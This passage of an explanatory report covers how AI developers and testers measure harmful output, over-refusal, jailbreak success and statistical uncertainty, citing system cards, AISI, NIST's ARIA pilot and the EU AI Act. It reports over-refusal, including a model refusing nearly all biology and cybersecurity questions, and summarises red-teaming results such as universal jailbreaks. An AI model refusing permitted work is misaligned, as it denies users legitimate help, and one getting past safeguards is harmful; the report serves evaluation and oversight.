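A provider might test its chat assistant on 3,000 prompts that imitate ordinary use, taking one output for each. If 12 outputs are harmful, the harmful content rate is 12 / 3,000, or 0.40 percent. If 10 of those 12 failures came from 100 prompts about self-harm, the assistant would be failing on 10 percent of the prompts in that category, which the overall rate would not show. The provider therefore needs to report the number of failures and prompts in every category.

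### Why the choice of prompts decides the rate

A system's measured rate of harmful content depends on the prompts used to test it. A prompt set can imitate ordinary traffic, concentrate on borderline requests (such as a nurse asking about lethal doses) or consist of openly harmful requests. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer to 5 percent of openly harmful requests, 2 percent of borderline ones and none of the rest. If 1 request in 100 in ordinary traffic is borderline and 1 in 1,000 is openly harmful, the assistant's rate on ordinary traffic is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 0.025 percent.

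Comparing rates from different kinds of prompts can therefore rank companies in the wrong order. The provider with a rate of 0.40 percent on everyday prompts has an assistant that fails 16 times as often in ordinary use as that of the competitor that published the 2 percent above, yet it would appear five times safer. To convert one rate into another, a reader would need to know how common each type of request is in real traffic, which changes whenever a product gains new features or a new group of users.

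Ordinary traffic best shows what users will encounter, but failures in it are so rare that the company needs a very large sample to study them. Openly harmful requests produce failures more quickly, until models learn to refuse nearly all of them. OpenAI introduced harder tests because scores on its older ones had become too high to show much difference between models. Borderline requests test a model's judgement and cause most of the disputes about grading.

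Deliberate attacks by users on the safeguards require a separate test, because none of the three kinds covers them. A rate measured on prompts that imitate ordinary use does not replace measurement in live use.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Reading thousands of outputs is slow and often unpleasant, so companies commonly use a language model as the grader. Two figures describe how accurate it is. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The flags include both the harmful outputs it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

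observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the chat assistant example, the observed rate is 0.004. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999, the estimated true rate is 0.003 / 0.899, or 0.33 percent. In counts, the grader wrongly flags about 3 of the nearly 3,000 harmless outputs, so about 9 of its 12 flags are real failures. It catches only 90 percent of failures, so there were probably about 10 in total, or 0.33 percent of the 3,000 outputs.

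With a specificity of 0.995, the estimate is −0.001 / 0.895, or about −0.11 percent, which is impossible. Such a grader would flag about 15 outputs even if all 3,000 were harmless, so the 12 flags could all be mistakes, and the test cannot measure the rate. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it fell from 0.90 to 0.80 while specificity stayed at 0.999, the estimate would rise only from 0.33 to 0.38 percent.

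The provider can largely avoid the problem by having people check every flag. If reviewers confirm 9 of the 12, the provider divides 9 by the sensitivity and gets 10 again, without needing to know the specificity. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the missed failures are among the 2,988 outputs that the grader passed. If there is only one, a random sample of 300 would include it about a tenth of the time. The provider can instead test the grader on outputs that people have already judged harmful, though these may be more obvious than the failures the grader misses in practice.

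Published evidence on model graders rarely includes the figures this correction needs. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, reports F1 scores for two models that classify text under a policy the user supplies. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct). Both models scored 82.9 percent on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test set and between 79 and 80 percent on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's general model GPT-5 Thinking scored 79.8 percent on the first set and 81.0 percent on the second. F1 does not count the harmless texts that a grader correctly passes, so it is not enough on its own to calculate specificity.

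A hypothetical grader with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent precision has an F1 of 80 percent. If 100 of 1,000 test texts are harmful, it catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 900 harmless ones, so its specificity is about 97.8 percent. On 3,000 harmless outputs, it would raise about 67 false alarms, over five times the total number of flags in the chat assistant example. Newer graders may well do better, and everyday outputs are probably easier to grade than a benchmark's difficult cases, but the human check is still needed even when a grader has a respectable F1 score.

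Running the grader several times on the same output reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't correct for a rule that the grader misinterprets in the same way each time. For its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI counted an image as violating its policy only on the consensus of 10 judgements by the grader.

### Over-refusal and severity

An assistant that refused every request would have a harmful content rate of zero but be useless. A company therefore also needs to report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. The test prompts should include some that only sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. OpenAI plots the two measures together for GPT-6 Astra, which improves on its predecessors both in handling harmful requests safely and in helping with legitimate ones. From the first result alone, readers could not rule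 out that the model simply refused more requests.

The over-refusal rate, like the harmful content rate, depends on the prompts used to measure it. In the system card for Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. It also said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports much higher refusal rates in outside tests. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and the testing company Vals AI found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

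All of these figures can be correct, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, and Anthropic had set the safeguards to err on the side of blocking. For a biologist, though, the 5 percent figure is badly misleading. Anthropic later reduced the false alarms for Fable 5.1 but expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

A plain count also gives a mild insult the same weight as detailed encouragement to commit suicide. Suppose that 9 of the 12 failures in the chat assistant example are mild, 2 are moderate and 1 is severe, and the provider gives these levels weights of 1, 10 and 100. If an updated version produces 3 harmful outputs, all severe, its harmful content rate falls from 0.40 to 0.10 percent, but its weighted total rises from 129 to 300.

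The weighted total depends on the choice of weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the old version scores 16 and the new one 9, so the update looks like an improvement again. A total of 100 could also come from one severe failure or a hundred mild ones. The provider can avoid both problems by publishing the number of failures at each level of severity, with or without a weighted total.

### What the system cards of late 2026 report

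Developers publish most of their harmful content results in system cards. The table shows the newer models' results on three tests from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and on the harmlessness tests from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 card.

| Test | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Production Benchmarks | Difficult conversations based on real use | On par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
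| GPT-6 Astra, users under 18 | Difficult examples based on real use, some of them adversarial | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories |
| GPT-6 Astra, image inputs | Forbidden requests combining text and images | Generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol; worse on hate, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, harmlessness | Requests touching on usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity | Mixed compared with Mythos 5 |

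OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's policies. Subtracting it from 100 percent gives a harmful content rate for that set of prompts. OpenAI warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic, because it built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly.

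This selection method also makes a new model's improvement harder to interpret. A new model that fails just as often as the old one in real use, but on different prompts, will score better because the test set is full of the old model's failures and has few of the new one's. OpenAI's results probably include real progress, since Astra also improved on other tests, but the size of the gain on these prompts isn't a good guide to the gain for users.

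Even OpenAI's own cards are hard to compare over time. The GPT-5.6 card covers only whether the model's output broke OpenAI's policies, while the Astra card also covers actions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company compares a new model with the latest versions of older ones, so an older model's score in a later card may differ from its score at launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), complained that changes in method had made many of the results incompatible with earlier cards. He cared more about how rarely a model made hateful statements in practice than about whether someone could coax one out of it, and he welcomed OpenAI's greater attention to real traffic.

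Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is harder still, because they use different prompts and judge the answers against different policies. They may also be testing different parts of the product. OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks without its system-level safeguards, but left the under-18 protections on for the teenage tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed this by changing the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai. A business that builds on either model with a different system prompt may not benefit from that change.

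These results can't support a ranking of the two companies. An independent tester would have to give both models the same prompts, with the same safeguards on or off, and use one grader for all the answers.

### The ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material

Rates of harmful output could have their most direct legal effect under the AI Act's new ban on systems that produce this material. The rates are irrelevant for a system built to produce it, but they could decide whether the ban covers a general image editor or a chat assistant that can make pictures. For such systems, the test under the new Article 5, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is whether the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and whether the safeguards "reliably prevent" it and correct misuse.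 A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating such material, so accidental output does not count.

Suppose a provider sends its image editor 2,000 requests for prohibited intimate images. The system produces 600 with its filters off (30 percent) and 2 with them on (0.1 percent). The 30 percent rate would make it very hard to deny that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible. The 0.1 percent rate supports the provider's case on safeguards, since the filters stopped all but 2 of the 600.

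A rate of 0.1 percent may or may not count as reliable prevention. At a million such requests a month, the system would still produce 1,000 images. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while Recital 12 also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The law probably does not require a rate of zero, but a low average is probably not enough if there is a known way around the safeguards. If one of the two successful prompts works every time, users will share it, and the average over 2,000 requests will be a poor estimate of how often the system produces such images in use. The provider should therefore repeat each successful prompt many times and report the results separately.

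The recital also requires the provider to account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards, so a test that uses only direct requests for harmful content would be weak evidence. A rate measured before release cannot show that the provider corrects misuse afterwards, so the provider also needs records of reports, fixes and retests.

The legal definition also determines the grading rule. For intimate images, the grader must check that the person is identifiable, that the depiction is realistic, and that it shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Edits that add no exposure, such as brightening an existing picture, do not count. Consent is harder to grade because it isn't visible in an image. A cautious provider could count every matching image for which the system did not check consent.

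The provider could report its safeguards the way OpenAI does for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI takes the images its grader labels as violations and measures the share caught by the prompt filter, by the image filter, and by at least one of the two. It also reports how much the prompt filter adds to the image filter, which would show a regulator whether the extra layer of protection is useful. But these shares don't show how many violating images there were. If the filters catch 95 percent, 10 images get through out of 200 and 1,000 out of 20,000. A provider that wants to use these figures as evidence under Article 5 therefore also needs to give the number of requests.

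Testing whether a system produces child sexual abuse material is harder to do lawfully, because generating the material is normally a crime. In Recital 13, the European Parliament and Council state that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation where a "without right" defence applies under national law. Whether that defence applies depends on the country, so a company needs legal advice before it generates any such material.

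According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, buyers of detection tools usually can't find out how a tool works or how much AI-generated abuse material it misses. Some tools are trained on real abuse images, while others rely on substitute signals and can miss an image if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A provider that doesn't know what share of this material its tool detects cannot correct the rate it measures, and a measured rate of zero may only mean that the tool missed everything.

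National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's global turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. On the day the ban began, it also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) found that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries that day, and that outsiders could not verify their safeguards. However, to act against a site built for nudification, an authority only has to prove the site's purpose.

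## Measuring resistance to jailbreaks

The attack success rate is measured in a test, and the jailbreak incident rate in real use. People often confuse them, although a company can easily have a high value for one and a low value for the other.

### Two rates with different denominators

The attack success rate counts attempts by testers:

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts in the test

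Suppose testers write 200 harmful requests and make 50 attempts at each. If 300 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 3 percent. If those successes involve 40 of the requests, the testers also got a harmful answer to 20 percent of the requests. Testers call both figures the attack success rate, so they have to say whether they are counting attempts or requests.

The jailbreak incident rate counts what a company finds among its actual users:

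jailbreak incident rate = confirmed jailbreaks in real use / amount of use

If a provider handles 50 million conversations a month and its reviewers confirm 60 jailbreaks, the rate is 1.2 per million conversations. This rate depends on how thoroughly the provider monitors for jailbreaks, and a provider that doesn't monitor at all can report zero. If monitoring catches 30 percent of jailbreaks, about 200 actually occurred. Monitoring that caught 90 percent would confirm 180, tripling the published rate to 3.6 per million with no change in user behaviour.

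The provider should therefore publish the share of conversations it screens and its estimate of how many jailbreaks it misses. It also needs a counting rule, because a jailbreak that 500 people copy from a forum could count as 1 incident or 500. A company that releases its model's weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to run can't calculate the rate at all, because it can't see most of the use.

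An attack success rate can't be converted into a number of jailbreaks per month, or the reverse, without knowing how many attacks users attempt. At a success rate of 3 percent, 100 attempts a month produce about 3 jailbreaks and a million produce about 30,000. Even then the estimate would be rough, because real attackers tend to copy attacks that already work.

### What an attack success rate has to state

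The review *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming. Practices differed in the attacker they assumed, the thing they tested and the resources they used. Its conclusion was that offering red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators "verges on security theater". An attack success rate is open to the same criticism unless the company states at least five conditions:

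- who the attackers were, what they already knew and how long they had
- how many attempts they made at each request, and whether they could learn from failures
- what access they had, from the public app to fine-tuning or the weights themselves
- which safeguards were on, including filters outside the model and account bans
- what counted as a success, and who decided.

The first two conditions make up most of the *attack budget*, along with any computing power the attackers used.

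The rule for counting an attack as successful can change the result a good deal. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five language-model graders agreed. An earlier version of the study, which covered two of the models, required only a majority of three graders.

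If each grader independently has a 60 percent chance of calling a borderline output harmful, a majority of three would count it as a successful attack 65 percent of the time, but a rule requiring four out of five would do so only 34 percent of the time. The stricter rule lowers the attack success rate without any change in the model. It probably also removes some false alarms, so neither rule is wrong, but rates measured under the two rules are not comparable.

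To count as a success, a jailbreak should also give the attacker something the safeguards were protecting. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because it hands cybersecurity requests to that model. A tester who gets a forbidden answer from Opus 4.8 has found a weakness, but has not reached Fable 5's stronger abilities. A model can also comply with a request but give instructions that are wrong or that a novice could not follow.

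### Repeated attempts

A low success rate for a single try can hide a high chance of eventual success. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each jailbreak attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, about 63 percent after 100 (1 − 0.99^100), and over 99 percent after 500. A person can make 100 attempts in an afternoon, and a program can make them in minutes.

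Tries are rarely independent, though, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that 1 request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. Repeating a request would then make no difference, and the formula would greatly overstate the danger for most requests. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once the attacker finds a method that works, nearly all of the next hundred tries may succeed.

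The defender can also react. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. A persistent attacker may therefore face a stricter model on the tenth try than on the first, unless the attacker opens a new account. A test that sends every attempt from a fresh, trusted account would miss this protection.

A company should measure the success of repeated jailbreak attempts directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate. It could report the share of harmful requests that testers got the model to answer within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with the same safeguards running throughout.

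### Time to the first success

Another approach is to measure how long a skilled attacker needs to break the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, uses this measure for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a range of malicious requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the first system by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Getting such help from the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

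The effort needed to develop a jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, but the finished attacks performed about equally well on both systems. An attack success rate measured only with those attacks would have shown almost no improvement.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies called the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric" and showed how much it varies. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. The team needed about five hours to break one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A company that publishes only the result for its best-defended category could therefore make its whole product seem better defended than it is.

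The measure also depends on who does the search. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. Another expert team might be quicker or slower, partly through luck, and a single search gives only one data point. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the correct result is "more than 40 hours", and the company should not describe the model as unbreakable.

Hours of search measure the effort needed to discover a jailbreak, which can be much greater than the effort needed to use one. The 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public, and anyone who copies a published jailbreak has the same advantage. Automation makes expert time an even less reliable measure of safety. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers who use such tools should report the computing cost and number of queries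 as well as the hours people spent.

### What the Code and the NIST framework ask for

Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. The method of release matters because attackers who have the weights can remove safeguards much more easily. According to AISI, they can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and disable separate monitoring, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer hosts.

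The Code does not define "sufficiently". A workable reading is that an attack must require more resources than the relevant misusers have, or that the company must be able to detect and stop it before it causes serious harm. The company would need to give the AI Office evidence for either claim. The word cannot sensibly mean "unbreakable", because AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the time of its report, and no company could then rely on safeguards to justify releasing a dangerous model.

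Appendix 3.3 requires companies' tests to examine how far their safeguards work as planned, how far people have circumvented, disabled or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Testing before release can answer much of the first question. The second also requires evidence of real jailbreaks, so a jailbreak incident rate would be useful even though the Code does not explicitly ask for one. AISI's automated attack illustrates the third, because safeguards can weaken as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

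The more a company relies on its safeguards to justify release, the broader and deeper this testing has to be. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the misusers in the company's own risk scenarios. If those scenarios include a well-funded criminal group, ten attempts by a generalist are not enough. The tests must also match the expected conditions of use, including the tools the model will have.

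The Code has no numerical profile of an attacker for jailbreak testing, so companies have to describe their own attacker and justify the choice. Its profile for model theft defines "non-state external threats" as comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

For evaluations in general, Appendix 3.4 suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. At eight hours a day, that gives one tester 160 hours, over 20 times the seven hours AISI needed for the better-defended system. Companies must also give evaluation teams adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

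NIST's voluntary framework is less demanding about how much effort testers should put into attacks. Its Measure 2.7 concerns the security and resilience of AI systems, and the Generative AI Profile adds the suggestions on red-teaming, circumvention and fine-tuning described earlier. Unlike Appendix 3.2, those suggestions don't tie the attack budget to a particular misuser. However, an organisation can turn the Profile's actions into red-team objectives and acceptance criteria, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out. A bank could decide, for example, that its chatbot must withstand 100 attempts by an experienced tester at each of 50 forbidden requests, but it would have to explain why it chose those numbers.

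*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts the framework for large models, recommends using independent red-teaming organisations where appropriate and warns against ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure. Both points apply to jailbreaks. A company's own staff know how its safeguards work, but they may share the assumptions of the people who built them.

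### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has also tested AI applications itself, in a pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested with scripted prompts (model testing), with people who tried to break them (red-teaming) and with people who used them normally (field testing).

The three tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. In the television task, red-teamers tried to make an application reveal plot spoilers, which stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. In the meal-planning task they tried to get recipes that broke a user's dietary requirements, and in the travel task they tried to get false information stated with confidence. Using substitutes let NIST open the exercise to the public without asking anyone to produce dangerous material. However,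 developers may guard against weapons questions much more heavily than against requests for plot spoilers, so the results are weak evidence of resistance to serious misuse.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the public red-teaming, which took place online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could apply, and 457 people enrolled. The results in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cover three combinations of model and task, and draw on feedback from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers and on expert annotations of 196 sessions.

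After each task, NIST asked the red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded and, on a five-point scale, how much effort this took. The first two answers can be used to calculate an attack success rate, though they depend on the testers' own judgement. NIST also asked whether successes were obvious, a sensible check because a tester may not know that a travel fact is false.

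Expert annotators reviewed 508 dialogues across the whole pilot. Their initial annotations included 185 judgements that an application had violated its guardrails and 445 that it had not (NIST, 2025). Judgements of a violation made up 29 percent of the clear answers but 19 percent of all 964 annotations, because the rest reached no decision. In a separate set that NIST calls calibrated, 49 of 267 judgements, or 18 percent, found a violation.

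These percentages combine results from attacks, scripted prompts and ordinary use, so none of them is an attack success rate. Some dialogues also received more than one annotation. NIST counted an application as violating its guardrails if it withheld permitted information, so the figures include over-refusal as well as successful jailbreaks.

NIST's separate scores for each kind of testing are more useful here. The table gives the annotators' guardrail-violation scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. Each application had a different task, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

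| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

All three applications scored worse under attack than in ordinary use. The gap was small for the travel planner and larger for the other two, so no fixed ratio can be used to predict everyday performance from red-team results. The meal planner did worst on scripted prompts, but Greenberg and colleagues attribute that result to the small sample, since NIST used only eight such prompts for that task. They decline to rank the models because the scores do not yet account for uncertainty.

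The television guide's field testers gave it the lowest possible risk score, 0.0, when asked whether it had revealed spoilers, while the annotators scored its guardrail violations at 3.26. Part of the difference may come from information the application wrongly withheld, which the testers weren't asked about. It is also hard to recognise a spoiler for a series one hasn't watched. A company that counts only the failures its users report could likewise underestimate its incident rate.

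NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, published on 18 September 2026. The approach is most promising for comparing how one application behaves under attack and in normal use. Testing safeguards against misuse for weapons or cyberattacks would need more skilled attackers and much more harmful tasks.

### Recent results

Government testers, researchers and companies have published jailbreak results for recent models. The table lists each result with the attack effort or test design.

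| Tester | Target | Attack effort or test design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Expert effort of about 10 minutes on one and over 7 hours on the other | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse on both |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Expert red-teamers using malicious cyber queries supplied by OpenAI | Universal jailbreak that worked across all the queries |
| Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence | Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts | Models resisted most attacks |
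| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests | Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests; Sol refused 59 percent |

The GPT-5.5 result from spring 2026 is the clearest sign that a determined expert could still defeat a leading model's safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it for new requests, so the model's average resistance to other attacks matters much less.

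The Italian study used a much broader test. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 attempts, the test averaged at least eight attempts per request per model across the three models. That is enough to find common weaknesses, but few compared with what a persistent attacker can make. The earlier version of the study includes a warning that the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall figures suggested.

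OpenAI reports that, on its own tests, the share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, almost a fivefold reduction. These shares may differ from attack success rates, because a model can answer without giving useful help, and OpenAI's separate classifiers may block an answer that the model would have given. The percentages alone also do not show how often attackers succeed if they keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59 percent.

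OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and attacked it with its latest automated red-teaming tools. Both tests are necessary. Old jailbreaks show whether earlier fixes still work, but a company has had time to defend against them, so a model that resists them may not resist new ones. New attacks better indicate how well the model will resist attacks after release, especially if outsiders design them.

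Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This finding is more informative about the worst case than an average is, but its value depends on how long the testers searched and how Anthropic defines critical severity. It also does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

More capable models are not automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the improvement in safeguards from one model to the next mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. A company that releases a more capable model therefore needs to repeat the attack tests, even if the previous version did well.

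## Stating how uncertain a measurement is

Harmful content rates and attack success rates come from samples, so a second test of the same model would usually give a somewhat different figure. The EU Code and the NIST framework both ask companies to allow for this variation, but neither prescribes a formula or sets an acceptable level of uncertainty.

### What the rules ask for

The Code of Practice is the more detailed of the two. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations of systemic risk to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Under the Code's glossary, a test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, and external validity if they are a usable guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. It is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

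The glossary also gives examples of how to demonstrate each quality. For internal validity, these include large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power (the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size). They are only examples, so a signatory could omit a power calculation if it showed rigour in some other way. The standard applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before release and repeats after important changes, but not to the lighter, often automated tests it runs during development.

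Under Measure 4.1, a signatory deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a safety margin for the uncertainty that remains after testing. The margin must reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

These requirements bind only signatories of the safety and security chapter. Annex XI requires providers outside the Code to report their results and metrics but does not mention intervals. The list of contents for a high-risk system's technical file does not mention them either. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for performance tests to include measures of uncertainty.

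### An interval for a harmful content rate

A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 percent. If a company repeated its test many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval works well for rare failures. For a measured rate p in a sample of n outputs, its two ends are:

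[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. In the chat assistant example, 12 of 3,000 outputs were harmful, so p is 0.004 and the formula gives 0.0046 ± 0.0023, or about 0.23 to 0.70 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over half the measured rate to 75 percent above it.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.17 to 0.63 percent here. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the company has proved its system never fails.

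Results for a single category are much less certain. The assistant failed on 10 of 100 self-harm prompts, and the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 5.5 to 17.4 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many prompts. These intervals assume that the grader judged every output correctly, so grader error adds uncertainty.

### When a test finds no failures

If a company tests 300 outputs and finds no failures, it can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would still be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

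If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. The table gives this limit for three test sizes, along with the higher limit that applies if there is one failure.

| Trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.10 percent | 0.16 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.010 percent | 0.016 percent |

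A company that wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. With exactly one failure, the same claim would have required about 47,000 trials. The company should set the number of trials before it starts, because a team that keeps testing until the result looks good will publish limits that are too low.

These limits are one-sided, which means they put the whole 5 percent allowance for error on the high side. The two-sided Wilson interval for 0 in 300 reaches 1.3 percent, so a company has to state which kind it used. If the grader catches only 90 percent of harmful outputs, the number of trials needed rises from 30,000 to about 33,000. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a paper on detecting changes in how models behave, cites 2026 work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an AI grader for this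 kind of claim.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

A company can also get 3,000 outputs by running 300 prompts ten times each. This takes less work than writing 3,000 prompts, but it gives less information about how the system would handle other requests. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once is more likely than others to do so again, so its ten runs are not independent. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Paraphrases of one question and replies within one conversation also form clusters.

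If every prompt has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is ρ, the outputs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, the 3,000 outputs provide about as much information as 545 independent outputs. Twelve failures still give a rate of 0.40 percent, but the Wilson interval is from about 0.12 to 1.4 percent, 2.7 times as wide as it would be if all 3,000 outputs were independent.

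The company has to estimate the clustering from its own results. One method is a formula that Miller set out in 2024, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reproduces. It starts with the ordinary standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) and adds a term for how far outputs in the same cluster deviate from the average together. Another method, used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), is to resample the data many times, always drawing whole questions with all their paraphrases.

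Neither method helps when there are no failures, because the data contain no information about how correlated outputs from the same prompt are. In the worst case, 30,000 clean outputs from 3,000 prompts count as only 3,000 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.10 percent instead of 0.010 percent. A company that wants to support a claim of a very low failure rate should therefore spend its budget on new prompts rather than more outputs per prompt.

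Ignoring clusters is a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study in which Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

### Whether a new version is safer

Suppose the company updates its assistant and tests both versions on 3,000 prompts each. The old version fails 12 times and the new one 6 times. The failure rate has halved, but this is weak evidence that the new version is safer. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 18 failures would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and 18 coin tosses split 12 to 6 or more unevenly about 24 percent of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when this probability is below 5 percent.

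The company could have foreseen the problem with a power calculation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at that 5 percent level, each version needs about this many independent prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

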